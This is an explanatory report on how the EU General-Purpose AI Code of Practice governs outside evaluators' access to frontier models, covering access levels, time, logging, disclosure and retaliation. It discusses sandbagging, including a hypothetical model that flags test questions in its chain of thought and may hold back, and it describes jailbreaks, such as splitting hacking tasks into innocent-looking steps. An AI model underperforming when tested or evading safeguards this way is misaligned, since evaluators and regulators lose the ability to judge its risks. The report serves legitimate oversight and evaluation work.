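# External evaluator access under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

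## What is the EU Code of Practice, and why does it involve outside evaluators?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. It is meant to help those companies comply with the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Developers that sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter promise, among other things, to let independent outsiders test their most capable models, both before release and while the models are on the market.

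The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. According to the Commission in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters offer every developer of a general-purpose model a way to show that it meets Article 53 of the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, which have extra duties under Article 55. This chapter contains all the provisions on outside evaluators.

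Nine independent experts led the drafting of that chapter, and it bears their names: Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance, following the division of subjects in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. They worked through several rounds of drafts, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts, as they recount in a statement that accompanies the chapter's full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk.)

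### Which models the chapter covers

Under the Act, an AI model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a cruder working test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total used to make a model is its training compute.

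General-purpose models "with systemic risk" are a much smaller class. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

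High-impact capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act relies partly on training compute. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a model is presumed to have these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, 100 times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, based on criteria such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk.

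The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act entered into force, and counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. Developers can estimate compute before a model exists, but a fixed threshold covers more models over time. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. On the day of publication, they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or consider thresholds based on capability. A pool of outside evaluators large enough for a dozen developers may be far too small for hundreds of models.

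### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties, on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models. In the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
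- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyber attack.

The article does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, and a company could read the duty to evaluate as one for its own staff. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how developers should carry out its requirements, and the Code supplies the method. Under the Code, outside evaluators will test a model before release, alongside the developer's own teams, and others will get free access to it afterwards, though both commitments have exceptions.

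The AI Office has since linked the use of outside evaluators to the AI Act. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* described them as a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, "as set out in" Article 55(1)(b). That is a generous reading, because point (b) covers the assessment and mitigation of risk but does not specify who must do the assessing. The reading could still matter a good deal to developers that have not signed the Code, because they must also comply with Article 55.

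Signing the code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard requested by the Commission. Those who follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses. The Act grants a "presumption of conformity" only for following harmonised standards, although CSET described it as the reward for signing the code. Signatories get the weaker benefit of following a route that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed as adequate. This route involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than one they devise themselves.

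The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce them, for instance by demanding information or access to a model, began only on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

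### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what happens when people use it. Some evaluations are question sets with an answer key. In red-teaming, testers try to get around the model's safeguards, as an attacker would. In a human uplift study, researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The Code lets the developer choose any method that suits the model and the risk, and also asks for some open-ended testing to catch behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

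Signatories must always examine four "specified" systemic risks: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also look for other systemic risks.

If a test finds no dangerous abilities in a model, that may only mean the test was poor. The testers may have written bad prompts or given the model no tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. How well testers can rule out these problems depends on the access the developer gives them.

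With *black-box access*, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. They might send the model a few hundred virology questions through an API (an interface for programs) and mark the replies. *White-box access* lets the evaluator examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs) or its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). An evaluator with this access could check whether a pattern in the activations appears whenever the model detects that it is being tested. The Code uses neither term, but it lists activations, gradients and raw outputs among the things that evaluation teams should get "as appropriate".

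Two other kinds of access matter just as much in practice. The first is access to the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise, but writes in its chain of thought that a high score might lead to restrictions. A tester who saw only the answer would have concluded that the model could not hack. The second is access to a *helpful-only version* of the model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use it to find out whether the model is able to write working attack code, which the public version would refuse to attempt. They need to know this because users find ways around refusals, and a thief who stole the weights could remove them with further training.

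### Why the Code brings in outsiders

Without outside evaluators, the developer alone chooses the risk levels it will accept, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the model is safe enough to sell. CSET pointed to assessments from before the Code which found that almost no frontier companies had defined acceptable risk thresholds. It also cited a report in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. These findings predate the Act's duties and don't prove that outsiders would have done better, but they show that in-house testing was patchy when companies answered only to themselves.

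The public is not well placed to make up for this, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their risk documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full reports go to the AI Office, whose capacity is limited. The chairs and vice-chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Days before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 staff. The two figures may not describe exactly the same unit, but with either number of staff the regulator could hardly test every frontier model itself.

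The other reason for involving outside evaluators is that no developer can count on employing experts in every relevant field. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice would really help to cultivate a pathogen is unlikely to be the person who can judge an attack on a power grid, and both may know little about political persuasion. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. The Code's list of methods includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are stand-in tests for subjects that a company cannot examine directly.

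The AI Office wants outside evaluators to have expertise in the subject and in testing, and to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. An evaluator may not meet both requirements, because people generally gain experience in testing frontier models by working with the companies that make them. Each additional person with deep access also increases the risk that a model or its secrets will leak, so the Code lets developers attach security conditions to that access.

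### Three groups of outside experts

EU rules on advanced models involve three sets of independent experts: evaluators under the Code, the scientific panel, and experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), in which the AI Office invited specialists to discuss the qualifications of evaluators under the Code, says that the discussion would not cover the other two groups.

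The Code is meant to secure access for outside evaluators who work with the developer. The developer selects them and gives them access because it has promised to. Their findings inform both its decision on whether to release the model and its Model Report, the document on the model's risks and safeguards that a signatory sends to the AI Office.

*Commission-appointed experts* work for the regulator. The Commission may evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk, and it may appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives it the power to appoint experts in paragraph 2 and the power to request access to the model in paragraph 3, although people often cite paragraph 3 for both, as the AI Office's disclaimer did. Unlike a request under the Code, a request from the Commission exposes a developer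 that refuses it to the risk of a fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. When choosing experts, the Commission must take into account their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, so recent contract work testing a signatory's model may count against an organisation.

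The *scientific panel* is a standing advisory body of 60 people, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, they advise the AI Office on which models to classify as carrying systemic risk, help develop evaluation methods, and warn of dangers. A formal warning, called a qualified alert, needs a simple majority of the panel and can prompt the Commission to open an evaluation. The European Commission records that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

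These groups can overlap. The Commission may appoint panel members, without an open call, to carry out its own evaluations. Three of the nine people who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter (Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung) now sit on the panel.

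## What must a signatory give outside evaluators before a model is released?

Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter sets out the main duty. Before release, a signatory must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to the tests by its own staff. The signatory must give these evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Exceptions apply to models no riskier than an accepted one and to signatories that searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable.

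Appendix 3.4 sets out what signatories must give model evaluation teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. On paper, then, an outside evaluator can expect the same kinds of access as an employee doing the same job.

The duty can also apply again after the first release, because it is part of the full risk assessment. A signatory must repeat that assessment when something seriously undermines its case for the model's safety, such as an upgrade that adds capabilities, although it can reuse earlier tests that are still valid. As worded, the duty also applies to each risk separately, so hiring a security firm to test for hacking ability does not cover biological risks, though one organisation could test for both if it had the expertise.

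External evaluations must meet the same standards as internal ones. The results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. Evaluators must also draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation), trying at least as hard as the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios would, and test how well the safeguards withstand attack. An evaluator who cannot meet these standards with the access offered can reasonably argue that the access is inadequate.

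### Access to the model

Appendix 3.4 lists activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards, all "as appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what each kind of access adds to a test.

Logits are the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and they convert directly into probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who draws 200 samples has about a 98% chance of never seeing it, yet a model with millions of users will produce it regularly. With logits, the evaluator can calculate that answer's probability in a single pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Measuring rare behaviour this way takes much less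 computation, but it only works for answers the evaluator has thought to write down.

Evaluators can use a model's activations to train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in them, to detect signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Gradients help testers attack the safeguards by showing which changes to a prompt or to the model's internal state would make a refusal less likely. Without gradients, testers have to find a working attack by trial and error, and a failed search is weak evidence of what a more patient attacker would find.

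Chains of thought can also expose sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites an April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by the non-profit evaluator METR. METR cautioned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. METR could not rule out sandbagging, but its caveat doesn't show that o3 was doing it.

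Evaluators need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, often a helpful-only version, to see what the model can do. They also need the version with safeguards to judge how well those safeguards work. Uuk recommended that the Commission secure access to both for its own evaluations, because testing only the public version may miss dangerous abilities.

The list omits fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own data), even though Appendix 3.2 gives it as an example of good elicitation and Appendix 3.3 mentions fine-tuning attacks on safeguards. An evaluator could still ask for it under the catch-all "other technical details" or because the required tests are impossible without it.

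### Information about the model

Evaluators should also get the model specification (the developer's account of how the model should behave), the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.

Without the specification, a tester cannot tell a fault from a design choice. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, matters for a similar reason. A model may decline a chemistry question because it cannot answer it or because the system prompt contains an instruction to avoid the subject.

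Access to training data and test sets helps evaluators guard against contamination. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may only reflect memorization. The training data also helps evaluators decide what to test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could at least disclose which sources they excluded, which dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) they left in, and which subjects fine-tuning covered. They found no frontier company that appeared to have told outside evaluators more than this.

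Outside evaluators who can see the developer's past results can notice where their own findings disagree, which may mean that one side made a mistake. OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator can do little with such a statement except repeat it, whereas a full internal report would let them check how hard the developer had tried to elicit the ability being tested.

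### Time

The Code calls for enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. It offers at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. A new method may need longer, and a developer could argue that a routine rerun of an existing test needs less.

Evaluators have often had far less time than that. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing question sets and try basic attacks, but usually can't build new tests or repeat failed ones. A short test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to falsely indicate one, though haste can cause either error.

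Longer tests delay a release. They may also be less relevant to the released model, because developers keep changing a model up to its launch and evaluators who start four weeks early may test a different version.

### Computing power, staff and engineering support

The signatory must provide adequate compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, which can greatly affect results. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, an evaluator who has compute for only one attempt will probably see it fail, but over five attempts the model has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can usually try again, so the five-attempt figure is often more relevant. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared eight developers' practice with Appendix 3.2, noted five-attempt scores in weapons-related tests and flexible limits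 on output length in cyber tests.

Evaluators also need enough staff, and the signatory can rely on the outside organisation's own assurance that they have them. The signatory must provide engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is. For example, if a broken tool stops the model from running its code, the model will fail a hacking exercise it might otherwise have passed, and evaluators will not be able to tell why from the score alone.

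### The ban on storing or analysing tests

Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that kept the questions could train the model to refuse those exact requests or teach it the answers, making the test worthless for the next model. It could also watch a test in progress and fix only the weaknesses the testers had found. Uuk similarly warned that developers could monitor the Commission's evaluations and adapt the model's behaviour.

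Under the Code, a developer needs outside evaluators' permission before logging their evaluations. In this one respect, the evaluators start from a stronger position than the European Commission, which can order a developer to disable logging during an official evaluation only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require.

The ban conflicts with developers' normal practice of recording model use to detect misuse, and a helpful-only version is the one they would most want to monitor. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected and what operations they performed. Logging accounts and connection times would probably comply with the ban, but logging prompts would not. The ban also limits engineering support, since an engineer cannot diagnose a strange refusal without reading it. Evaluators can solve this by allowing engineers to read particular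 transcripts, which is easier if the two sides have agreed on a procedure beforehand.

### How much access is "adequate"?

The chapter's glossary does not define "adequate", but it defines the nearby terms "including" and "appropriate". "Including" introduces a minimum list that can be extended. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art", or newer methods that go further. So if a test needs activations, the phrase "as appropriate" does not justify withholding them. But the developer makes the initial judgement about what a test needs, and Appendix 3.5 contains no procedure for an evaluator who disagrees.

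Other parts of the text give signatories some discretion. Scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and signatories must consider the security risks of deeper access when they decide what is adequate. As an example of these risks, Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a model's token probabilities to work out details of its architecture.

The same paper proposes three access levels to make "appropriate" more concrete. It matches each level to one of the standards in the word's definition, and each level includes everything in the one before.

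| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, helpful-only version, versions saved during training, safety filters on or off | Specification, system prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, filter responses | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods behind internal results | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
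| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom objective, full access to safety filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, safety datasets | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1. They think AL1 might suit a minor update or a new model with low systemic risk. They reserve AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or for cases where technical protections make deep access safe.

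The paper's case against limited access rests on a review of earlier research. Testers can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Attacks on a model's internal state have exposed harmful abilities that prompts missed entirely. Much of this evidence comes from tests on models with downloadable weights, because the paper found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access (access to a model's internals) to a closed model. It is good evidence that deeper access finds more, but it cannot show how much evaluators have missed in any particular commercial model.

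Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outsiders need to examine model internals to uncover hidden risks. Alejandro Tlaie co-wrote both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

AL1 looks too low for most new frontier models. It leaves out fine-tuning, as well as activations, gradients and logits, all three of which Appendix 3.4 names. Yet outside evaluations must follow Appendix 3.2, which requires "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation, and the chapter's opening principles add that appropriate measures will often have to reach the state of the art. The exemption for similarly safe models will spare many minor updates from outside testing, so there may be few cases left in which AL1 is enough. AL2 is the better reading for a model with new capabilities. Charnock and colleagues call it "clearly within reach" because they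 think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with the remaining risks. They also acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current practice.

Under the rules for its own evaluations, the Commission can set minimum connection speeds and ask to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. The developer must also remove constraints that "materially impede" the work. None of this binds a signatory under Appendix 3.5, but it would be hard for the AI Office to treat a slow, heavily rate-limited API as adequate for outside evaluators when it would reject one for its own evaluations.

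### What the AI Office and the public learn

Most of what the AI Office learns about an outside evaluation comes from the signatory's Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must explain how it decided to go ahead with the model, and whether and how the outside evaluators' input informed that decision. The signatory could still release the model after a worrying evaluation, as long as it found the risk acceptable under its own criteria and justified this to the AI Office.

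Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to report the access and resources that its own teams and the outside evaluators received, so the AI Office can compare the two. The signatory can instead arrange for the evaluators to describe their access directly to the AI Office, which seems better when the two sides disagree about what was adequate. The report must also contain all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For outside tests, the signatory would presumably need the evaluators' permission to handle those samples.

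Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches any available reports from the evaluators and explains why the evaluators were qualified. The European Commission is developing a scoring system that should make those explanations easier to judge. Existing confidentiality agreements can prevent the signatory from attaching a report, and evaluators still control the publication of their findings.

The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the day of release, with no redactions except those required by national security laws. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The signatory must still send an interim version without delay, but that version only has to contain the reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to the risk landscape. The AI Office might therefore read that outside evaluators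 supported a release three weeks before it sees their report or learns how little access they had.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objected that developers do not have to disclose certain judgements as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. The objection is slightly overstated for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to record "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But only the AI Office can make that request, and it has to know what to ask for.

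The public is entitled to much less information. When a signatory has to publish a summary under Measure 10.2, the summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information. The measure does not specifically require the signatory to name the evaluators, describe their access or publish their report.

### A hypothetical biology evaluation

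Suppose a signatory is eight weeks from releasing a new model. In the signatory's risk scenario, someone with a biology degree but no experience with pathogens wants to produce a dangerous virus. The signatory asks an independent biosecurity laboratory to find out how much the model would help this person.

The laboratory requests the release version and the helpful-only version of the model, with chains of thought, activations and the ability to fine-tune. It also asks for a list of the biology material in the training data, the developer's earlier biology results and 20 business days. The developer agrees to everything except activations, which it considers too great a security risk.

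In the first week, the evaluators write 300 questions about solving problems in the laboratory, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. They ask both versions each question five times, for a total of 3,000 runs. Some runs crash because a literature search tool keeps timing out. The evaluators let the developer's engineers read only the transcripts of those runs. The engineers fix the tool, and the evaluators repeat the failed runs.

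The release version refuses most questions and gets 9% right. The helpful-only version gets 64%, compared with 40% for a group of virologists with internet access. The training data includes the source of 50 questions. When the evaluators drop these, the score falls only slightly, to 62%, so memorisation does not explain the result. In several wrong answers, the model notes in its chain of thought that the question looks like a safety test. It may have been holding back, but the evaluators cannot investigate this further without access to its activations, so they report 62% as a lower bound.

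Next, the evaluators attack the safeguards. With jailbreaks and light fine-tuning, they get the release version to correctly answer 30 of the remaining 250 questions after it had refused them. The developer adds a filter and removes fine-tuning from the public product. The evaluators then repeat the attacks that are still possible and get two correct answers. The developer decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

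In its Model Report, the developer explains that the outside evaluators' findings led to the new filter. It lists the access it gave, states that it refused to share activations, and attaches the laboratory's report with a note on the evaluators' experience in virology. The AI Office can ask why activations were too risky to share and whether the developer's own staff used them to look for sandbagging.

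The AI Office would find it harder to judge whether this model is more dangerous than a competitor's. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, developers' biology evaluations are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The laboratory averaged its scores over five attempts and compared the model with virologists. Another evaluator might count a question as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, and compare the model with students. Both evaluations could meet the Code's standards, but a score of 62% would mean something quite different in each.

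## What access and legal protection must evaluators get after release?

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators "adequate free access" to the model, so that they can help monitor it. The only exemption is for similarly safe or safer models, and it applies separately to each risk.

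This promise gets less attention than the one about pre-release testing. Signatories and the AI Office discussed post-market monitoring in July 2026, but CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes only one part of that discussion, a presentation on analysing how people use a model.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered outside testing both before and after release in a single commitment, and called the post-release testing "exploratory". The final version of the chapter makes post-release testing part of post-market monitoring, which lasts until the developer takes the model off the market. METR (2025) separates the two in the same way in a template Framework that developers can copy freely.

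Measure 3.5 also lists eleven examples of monitoring methods, such as bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and anonymous reporting channels. Signatories only have to take these methods into account, but they must give evaluators access to the model even if they run a generous bug bounty.

### What evaluators can use

According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, evaluators must have access to:

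- the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, along with any chains of thought it has.

The most capable version may differ from one risk to another. If a developer sells a general model and a version tuned for programming, the programming version may be the right one for testing cyber risks and the general one for testing manipulation.

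Access to the released version mainly saves evaluators money, since they could usually buy it. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is more valuable because developers do not normally sell it. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits on a commercial model may also prevent evaluators from collecting enough runs for a statistically significant result. Evaluators could argue that access with such tight limits is not "adequate".

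The developer's duty to give evaluators access covers the less restricted version of a product, and it applies only once that product is on the market. It does not cover a stronger model that the developer uses only internally.

The signatory can provide access through an API, on its premises (with transport included), on hardware it supplies, or by making the weights publicly available for download, whichever is appropriate. An API suits many evaluators in different countries. On-site access gives the signatory more control over a helpful-only version, but takes up more of a small team's time.

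With downloadable weights, evaluators can also examine the model's internals and run tests that the developer cannot see. Without them, the access listed in Measure 3.5 is fairly shallow. Charnock and colleagues classify helpful-only versions and raw chains of thought as black-box access, and the measure does not mention activations, gradients, logits or fine-tuning. An evaluator could argue that "adequate" access to a version includes its internals when a test requires them. The recital on interpretation in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues would support this, because it tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But the argument is not strong, because the drafters named these internals in Appendix 3.4 and left them out here.

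### How evaluators apply

Signatories must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications". If they do, researchers can apply without waiting for an invitation. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures can differ between the three kinds of access. A developer might admit 30 teams to the released version, 15 of them to its chains of thought, and four to the helpful-only version.

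*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the Code as requiring outside evaluation, including monitoring after release, only to the extent that signatories can find qualified assessors. That exception appears in Appendix 3.5 but not in Measure 3.5, so a signatory that receives too few good applications after release must still provide access to an adequate number of evaluators. It may need to relax its criteria or approach people directly.

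### How this differs from pre-release evaluation

| | Pre-release evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Post-release access (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Inform the decision to release | Find out whether the risk is still acceptable |
| Who initiates it | The signatory searches for evaluators and appoints them | Evaluators apply |
| Who pays | The signatory provides compute and engineering support; the Code does not mention fees | Access is free, but the Code does not cover evaluators' other costs |
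| Depth of access | Can include activations, gradients, logits and training data | Model versions and chains of thought |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No minimum |
| Use of results | The Model Report must explain whether and how they informed the release | They may lead to an updated Model Report |
| Test data | No storage or analysis without permission | Analysis allowed to assess or mitigate systemic risk; no training without permission |

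"Free" almost certainly means free of charge, because the same passage allows security restrictions. But evaluators still have to pay their staff, and perhaps pay for computing power to run their own tools. This favours organisations with grants or government funding. However, an evaluator who receives no money from the developer has less reason to please it.

The lack of a minimum period could make it hard for researchers to check one another's work. Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication requires stable access to the same model, even after newer versions have replaced it. Measure 3.5 does not guarantee such access. If a developer retires a version two months after release, a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's tests.

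The signatory must report pre-release evaluators' access and findings in the Model Report, but there is no equivalent requirement for evaluators who test the model after release. The AI Office can ask the signatory about its monitoring processes and key decisions, but it won't automatically learn how many evaluators applied or how many the signatory turned down.

If post-release findings materially undermine the signatory's case that the risks are acceptable, the signatory must update its Model Report and repeat the full risk assessment, which normally includes another round of outside evaluation. If it concludes that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

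### What the signatory can do with the results

Before release, the signatory needs evaluators' permission to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests. After release, it may access, store and analyse evaluation results without their permission, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. The looser rule suits monitoring because the signatory needs to see the results to fix the weaknesses they reveal. It also makes misuse of a helpful-only version easier to notice.

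The signatory still needs express permission to train its models on evaluators' inputs or outputs, since such training would make a repeat of the test worthless. But the chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which does not include a small safety filter that screens prompts. Read literally, the rule would let a signatory train its filter on the evaluator's prompts without permission. That might protect the public sooner, but it would spoil the test in much the same way. Evaluators can reduce the problem by holding back some prompts until the signatory has made its changes, although the signatory may be able to see everything they have already run through an API.

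### The promise not to retaliate

Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Suing a researcher for breaking the terms of service would be legal retaliation. Closing the researcher's account would presumably be technical retaliation, though the chapter defines neither term. The promise applies as long as the evaluators:

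1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission;
2. do not deliberately view, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law, and, if they come across any, keep only the necessary minimum, share none of it and erase it as soon as they legally can;
3. do not deliberately put public safety and security at significant risk through what they do with the model;
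4. do not turn their findings into threats against the signatory, users or others in the supply chain (disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat);
5. follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

Under the conditions on availability, user data and public safety, testers lose protection only for intentional acts. A tester who accidentally crashes the service, or comes across a stranger's medical records and handles them properly, stays protected. The public safety condition is harder to apply, because testing a helpful-only version often means asking for dangerous material. Writing attack code and running it on an isolated computer should be acceptable, but using it against a real company would not be. Charnock and colleagues mention such misuse by malicious evaluators as a risk of giving people helpful-only versions.

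The promise may cover only evaluators whom the signatory has selected, because it refers to "the independent external evaluators" in a passage about them. A researcher who finds the same flaw through an ordinary paid account may get no protection. Pre-release evaluators may have no protection beyond their contracts, because Appendix 3.5 contains no similar promise.

The wording is also narrower than the chapter's language about whistleblowers. One of Measure 8.3's examples of a healthy risk culture is not retaliating "in any form", which explicitly includes indirect harm, against people who report systemic risks to the authorities after working for the signatory. Signatories promise evaluators only that they won't retaliate by legal or technical means, so a developer could perhaps cut a critic's research grant without breaking its commitment.

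### The 30-business-day rule

The signatory writes its own disclosure procedure, but the procedure must specify that the signatory cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The signatory can set a shorter limit. The delay gives it time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it.

Signatories can delay publication beyond six weeks if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception is most likely to apply to the most serious findings, such as a reliable method for extracting instructions for a biological weapon. There are good reasons to keep such findings secret for longer, but the measure does not set an upper limit or require anyone other than the signatory to agree that the delay is necessary.

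The rule concerns publication, so telling the AI Office privately before the 30 days end would not seem to break it, although an access agreement might contain stricter confidentiality terms.

### A university team finds a safeguard failure

Suppose four computer scientists at a university want to test a signatory's model for cyber risks. They apply under the published criteria, and the signatory accepts them. It gives them API access to the released version and its chains of thought, and a locked-down laptop for testing the helpful-only version.

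The team sets 40 hacking exercises on an isolated network. The released version refuses all of them when asked directly. They then split each exercise into small, innocent-looking steps spread over several conversations. With this technique, the released version completes 31 exercises and the helpful-only version completes 33, so the safeguards do very little against it. In its chains of thought, the model treats each step as routine maintenance and never connects it with the others.

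The researchers report the problem on Monday 1 February. The developer can read their results and redesign its filter, but it cannot train the model on their prompts without asking. It normally cannot delay publication beyond Monday 15 March, ignoring public holidays. The developer breaks its promise if it threatens to sue the researchers over the paper or closes their account because of it.

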